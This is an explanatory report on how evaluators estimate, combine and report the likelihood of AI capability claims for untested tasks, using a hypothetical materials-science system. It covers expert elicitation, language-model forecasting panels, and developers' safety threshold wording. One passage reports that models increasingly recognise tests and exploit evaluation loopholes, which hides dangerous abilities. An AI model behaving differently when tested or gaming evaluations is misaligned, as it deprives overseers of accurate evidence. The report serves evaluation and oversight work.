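Confidence in a claim falls with each step in the argument for it, because every step has to be right. Confidence can rise when separate arguments support the same claim and any one of them would be enough. If two arguments are each 80% likely to be sound and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound.

Most evidence makes a claim more likely without establishing it, so the evaluator multiplies the odds on the claim by how many times more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Say a developer starts with a 20% probability that the model can run the materials project, which is odds of 1 to 4. One result that is three times as likely if the claim is true raises the probability to 43%. A second such result raises it to 69%, provided the two results are independent both if the claim is true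 and if it is false. If the second test repeats the first in another form, the probability stays at 43%.

Independence is hard to achieve even when people design for it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would work where another failed. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. The materials developer's chemistry questions and software tasks have a similar weakness, since a model that loses track of a project in the third week could pass both. A month-long simulated project with faulty equipment would add better evidence than another benchmark of short questions.

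### Asking experts

An evaluator who can't calculate a probability can ask experts to estimate it. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first give estimates and reasons without consulting one another. An organiser sends round an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified version to estimate the probabilities for a risk calculation from a model's capabilities.

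Experts can agree and still be wrong, so the statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to test them. Besides the target questions, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a best guess and a range. An expert whose 90% ranges miss at least 7 of 10 true values is either badly overconfident or extremely unlucky, because well-calibrated ranges would miss that many in only about one in 110,000 sets of ten questions. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow, and may give the worst performers none.

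The tests are worth doing. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. It set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted combinations were slightly less accurate statistically, but their ranges were narrow enough to make up for it.

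Cooke and colleagues recommend combining experts' full probability distributions rather than averaging the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining the distributions keeps the disagreement visible.

The main limitation is that the calibration questions are only a proxy for the target questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, which is why they needed experts. Someone who accurately predicts a model's score on next month's coding benchmark may have no special insight into three months of laboratory work. The materials developer should therefore include calibration questions about long or physical projects, such as the unpublished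 results of recent attempts to automate laboratories.

### Language models as the panel

A Delphi study can take months and cost a lot. Barrett and colleagues proposed using language models as the experts. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, for up to five rounds. On 100 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. They then asked the panel about doubts in the cyberattack case. It gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a model down, and its answers varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs.

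Consistent answers may still be wrong, and fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Giving the copies different roles adds little, so the panel is closer to a single expert than to fifty. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found that different roles played by the same model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. When two different models played the same role, their estimates were 4.8 points apart on average, and discussion reduced the gap only to 4.4.

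Lorenz and Fritz also tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, much better than guessing the average of the other agents. But when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates were nearly useless. The panels' accuracy depended on information the models already had about the agents, and they would have no such information about a new system.

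The panels' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the panel had seen, a situation that is common when someone asks about an untested ability of a new system. Human experts have difficulty too, and two human panels that Lorenz and Fritz used for comparison differed by an average of 16.6 points. A language-model panel's probabilities deserve little weight on their own, but the panel is cheap enough to run many times, which makes it useful for finding badly worded questions and seeing which evidence changes the answer.

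### Scoring the method of prediction

Even if a system has no track record in a domain, the method used to predict its performance there may have one. Evaluators could build that record by applying the method to domains that have since been tested, using only what people knew before the tests, and comparing its predictions with the results. ADeLe's tests on withheld benchmarks do this on a small scale. Barrett and colleagues compare such a record to a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be about 95% confident in the next one, even though that day has never happened before.

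A record of predictions about other new domains is probably the best available substitute for a track record in the untested one. Evaluators can build it without attempting the dangerous task and use it to compare methods. If they use demand ratings, trend lines and a panel of chemists to predict performance in the same twenty new domains, the results will show which method deserves the most trust. Cooke's method already compares human experts this way.

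The most serious objection to relying on a method's track record is that the record covers only domains that eventually became testable. Domains that never do, such as the most dangerous ones, may be different, and a method that predicts badly in them could still have a perfect record. Evaluators can partly address this by choosing harmless domains that share the target's difficult features. To support a prediction about a long laboratory project, for example, a method needs a record of predicting the outcomes of several harmless laboratory projects, not just scores on short written tests.

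The record will also be short. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to methods of developing software, and the same arithmetic works for methods of prediction. If a method has been right in ten domains out of ten and the next domain is like the others, it has an 11 in 12 chance (about 92%) of being right again. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. Thousands of questions from 20 benchmarks don't solve this, because the questions within a benchmark have so much in common. The evaluators also have to record each prediction before the first test.

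A method can also be well calibrated on average but misleading about a particular kind of claim. Suppose it gives every claim a 70% chance, and 70% of the claims come true. If 90% of the software claims come true but only 50% of the laboratory claims do, the method is well calibrated overall but misleading for the materials developer. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps with the choice of reference class across the whole set, but that statistical tools can't settle it for an individual case. A bad record is therefore more informative than a good one. Lorenz and Fritz rule out methods that are inaccurate on checkable questions, but they treat accuracy on those questions as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one.

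Suppose the materials developer's method gives the project an 80% chance. It gave about the same chance to 20 earlier claims about untested work, and 14 of them came true. Adding two imaginary claims, counted first as both false and then as both true, gives a range of 64 to 73%, so the 80% was too high. The developer must also allow for the possibility that laboratory work is unlike anything in those 20 cases. If the chance of this is 30%, and the developer assumes nothing about what would happen then, the lower end becomes 0.7 × 64%, or 45%, and the upper end becomes 0.7 × 73% + 30%, or 81%. Another hundred settled claims of the old kind would still leave the range at least 30 points wide. To narrow it further, the developer would have to find out how laboratory work differs from the work in those claims.

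## Reporting the claim and acting on it

Most people who act on the materials developer's claim will read only a sentence or two about it and never see the calculation behind its range of 45 to 81%. Those sentences should cover both likelihood, which is how probable the claim is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for that estimate is.

### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two evaluators each give a system a 60% chance of completing its next project. One has watched it complete 60 of 100 similar projects. The other has only asked some chemists, whose opinions deserve about as much weight as three successes in five trials. If the system then fails ten projects in a row, the first estimate falls to 60 out of 110, or 55%, and the second to 3 out of 15, or 20%. Someone who has to bet on the next project today can treat the two estimates alike, but someone who can wait has more reason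 to run further trials in the second case, because a few results could change that estimate a lot.

Developers can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. Barrett and colleagues explain that it is hard to support the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, and easier to support the claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. Readers can't make much use of a confidence level unless they know which claim it applies to.

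The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports confidence and likelihood separately. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose a level of confidence, and they add a likelihood if they can quantify the uncertainty. In the panel's 2014 report on climate impacts, any finding with a likelihood has high or very high confidence unless otherwise stated. Few claims about untested AI abilities would qualify for a likelihood under that practice. But a buyer or regulator still has to make a decision, so a wide range marked "low confidence" is more useful than no range.

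US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets its own scale of likelihood words. It also forbids them to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" and "likely" together to mean "almost certain".

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 80 to 95% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 55 to 80% |
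| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 20 to 45% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 5 to 20% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Without a scale, the confusion is worse. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

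Publishing a scale only partly solves this. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports that members of the public in 24 countries read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Readers understood the terms better when the numerical range appeared beside them in the sentence, and adding the range takes a writer almost no effort.

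### From "could not rule out" to "some uncertainty"

AI developers mostly report capability claims in words, without numbers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model able to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could provide such help. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside red teams reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

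As Anthropic describes the policy, the stronger safeguards apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it, so doubt is enough to require them. Anthropic still had to make one inability claim, because it had to determine that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before releasing the model at this level.

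OpenAI made a similar decision that July for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a rating for systems that can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the same. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5.

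The phrase "could not rule out" explains a decision but gives almost no information about likelihood, because it applies equally to a 1% chance and a 60% chance. It is also true of nearly every model, since no finite number of failures excludes an ability completely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A clean result from a model that may have recognised the test is weaker evidence of inability than the same result from a model that could not.

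Anthropic's wording about its models' chemical and biological weapons capabilities changed during 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, the company's February policy put less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, a precautionary wording it used again for Opus 5 in July. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos 5.1, stated outright that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The company judged "with some uncertainty"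 that the model does not reach CB-2.

In sixteen months, the doubt had shifted from known weapons to new ones. The last phrase is better than saying nothing, but a reader can't tell whether it means a 5% or a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. An independent review by MCNAIR found that the CB-2 judgment depends mostly on what the model failed to do in exercises with experts and non-experts, such as show strategic judgment and produce expert-level ideas. The judgment is therefore an inability argument, and its strength depends on the effort that went into those exercises.

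Developers also sometimes use one word for both likelihood and confidence. The September card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Greater uncertainty can legitimately raise a probability. If a company that had estimated a 1% risk now thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is 10%, and that it is otherwise still 1%, its estimate rises to 2.8%. But "low" alone doesn't show whether the company found new danger or became less confident in its old tests.

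Such words are even harder to interpret when one claim rests on several others. One main claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Of the four claims listed under it, two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify the stronger word depends on how independent they are. Suppose the probability starts at 50% and each of four lines of evidence would lower it to 30% on its own. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 3%. If they all depend on the same assumption, it may stay near 30%.

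### Who has to prove what

Cars and aircraft have standards that fix how much assurance is enough for a given risk. As Barrett and colleagues note, advanced AI has none, so people argue about who should have to prove what. Some want regulators to show that a danger is real before they act. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replies that too high a standard of evidence makes regulators systematically neglect some risks, and that industries used the same demand to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. On this view, regulators should first make developers help produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

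Some of this disagreement disappears once the costs of error are written down. Let p be the probability that a capability claim is true, C the cost of acting on it, and B the benefit of having acted if it is true. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > C, or p > C / B

The figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost of acting | Benefit if the claim is true | Act if the probability exceeds |
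|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to a model that might help build a weapon | $10 million | $1.6 billion of harm avoided | 0.6% |
| Buy the materials system | $1 million | $1.5 million | 67% |

A 5% chance that the system has the capability would justify adding safeguards but not buying the system. It is therefore consistent for a company to add safeguards on weak evidence while its customers demand strong evidence before they pay.

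Uncertainty about the probability matters when the range includes the break-even point. The materials range is 45 to 81%, and the buyer breaks even at 67%. At the bottom of the range, the purchase loses $325,000 on average, and at the top it gains $215,000. At the midpoint of 63%, a trial that resolved the uncertainty would be worth up to $315,000 to the buyer, so a cheaper pilot that resolved most of it would be a good investment. The safeguards decision needs no such trial unless the probability might be below 0.6%.

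B is usually the least reliable number here. If the safeguards would avoid only $16 million of harm, the threshold rises from 0.6% to 63%, and nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented attack to within a factor of a hundred. The benefit also depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the filters, until April 2026. False alarms do harm too. Anthropic accepts that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, will continue to block some harmless requests. A biology filter that did the same could delay someone working on a vaccine.

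### Objections to precautionary claims

The thresholds are vague because "significantly assist" and "meaningfully help" do not specify a success rate, a group of people or a comparison. In the laboratory trial of novices, the pooled estimate was that models multiplied success by 1.42. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether that is meaningful, even if they knew the estimate was exactly right. With a threshold such as "doubles the share of novices who finish", they would at least know what to measure. The August risk report also revised the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons, so "not crossed" in February and "not crossed" in September may refer to different thresholds.

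A warning that a model might help build a weapon can also serve as advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as tools for the hardest technical problems, and says strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards made a general release possible. Developers can also earn praise for precaution. NTI, which works on biosecurity, lists OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence as a best practice in *Risky Business*. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and filters that turn away paying users are some evidence that a company means it. But the warning isn't proof that the model is useful. If a developer rates a model "High" because of a 2% chance that it could help a novice build a weapon, a drug company learns almost nothing from that rating about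 whether to buy the model.

Evaluators worry most that developers make these decisions without evidence anyone else can use. In September, Anthropic's test of political influence campaigns put Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because models had become too capable for the test and its targets were simulated people. That was an honest reading, but it meant that whether the model had reached the threshold was still unresolved when it was released.

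Companies have responded by offering outsiders more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that key companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the access Anthropic is offering will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator with access gains no evidence until they have run a test that could have gone against the company, on the right version of the model, and can publish the result.

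Those conditions often don't hold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model come too late to catch harm during development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. The point about timing holds even though Apollo is moving into this business and so has an interest in the conclusion.

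Outside reviewers with access to non-public material can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewers who had seen non-public material concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Their finding concerns how much confidence the report justifies, and the risk could still be very low. METR (2026) published the original review with an update covering changes it expected Anthropic to make and an appendix on its review process, so readers can see what the reviewers saw and where they disagreed with Anthropic.

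### A report on the materials project

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking, for any capability claim, what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A report on an untested task also has to state how likely the claim is to be true, how much confidence there is in that estimate, and a date after which nobody should rely on the report.

Suppose the materials developer has run several of the tests proposed in earlier sections. Its forecasters combined the results and gave the claim the 80% chance on which the range of 45 to 81% is based. The test results below are invented.

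| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model, with its named scaffold and robotic laboratory, would complete at least half of three-month projects to make a new solid with a stated property. Budget fixed; no human advice after the first day; a second laboratory confirms the result. |
| Tests on the target task | None |
| Benchmarks | Strong on chemistry questions and day-long software tasks. Neither requires a decision about what to try next. |
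| Single decisions | Chemists who didn't know the source rated the model's next experiment at least as good as the researcher's in 165 of 300 cases from finished projects. |
| Changed details | In 12 of 40 altered cases, the model followed the compound's name and ignored the new measurements. |
| Simulated project | Completed 7 of 10 one-month simulations with faulty equipment (95% interval 35 to 93%). |
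| Similar systems | Agents given open research questions kept to weak plans. Those were other models, working in another field. |
| Weakest link | Nothing has tested whether the system can recover from its own mistakes over three months on real equipment. |
| Likelihood | 45 to 81% |
| Confidence | Low. Only the simulation resembles the whole task, and it lasted a third as long. |
| What would change the estimate | Twenty real projects: 15 or more successes would support the claim, 5 or fewer would defeat it, and anything between would leave it unresolved. |
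| Expiry | Six months from the date of the report, or sooner if the model, scaffold or laboratory changes |

The likelihood is given as a range of numbers because no single term on the intelligence scale covers 45 to 81%, which runs from "roughly even chance" to "very likely". At the cut-offs of 15 and 5, a 95% interval for the success rate lies entirely above and entirely below one half, respectively. The developer has to fix these cut-offs before the first project starts.

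The choice of six months is a matter of judgment. Anthropic (2026) proposed the same maximum interval between developers' risk reports. For a claim that a named version can do something, the date mainly protects buyers from changes in the laboratory and from paying for a system that a newer one has surpassed. A claim that the same version cannot do something needs an earlier date, because a better scaffold could make it false the following week.

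A buyer who breaks even at 67% should not purchase the system based on this report. The cheapest useful next step is to pay for the first month of two or three real projects and check whether the model changes its plan when an experiment fails.
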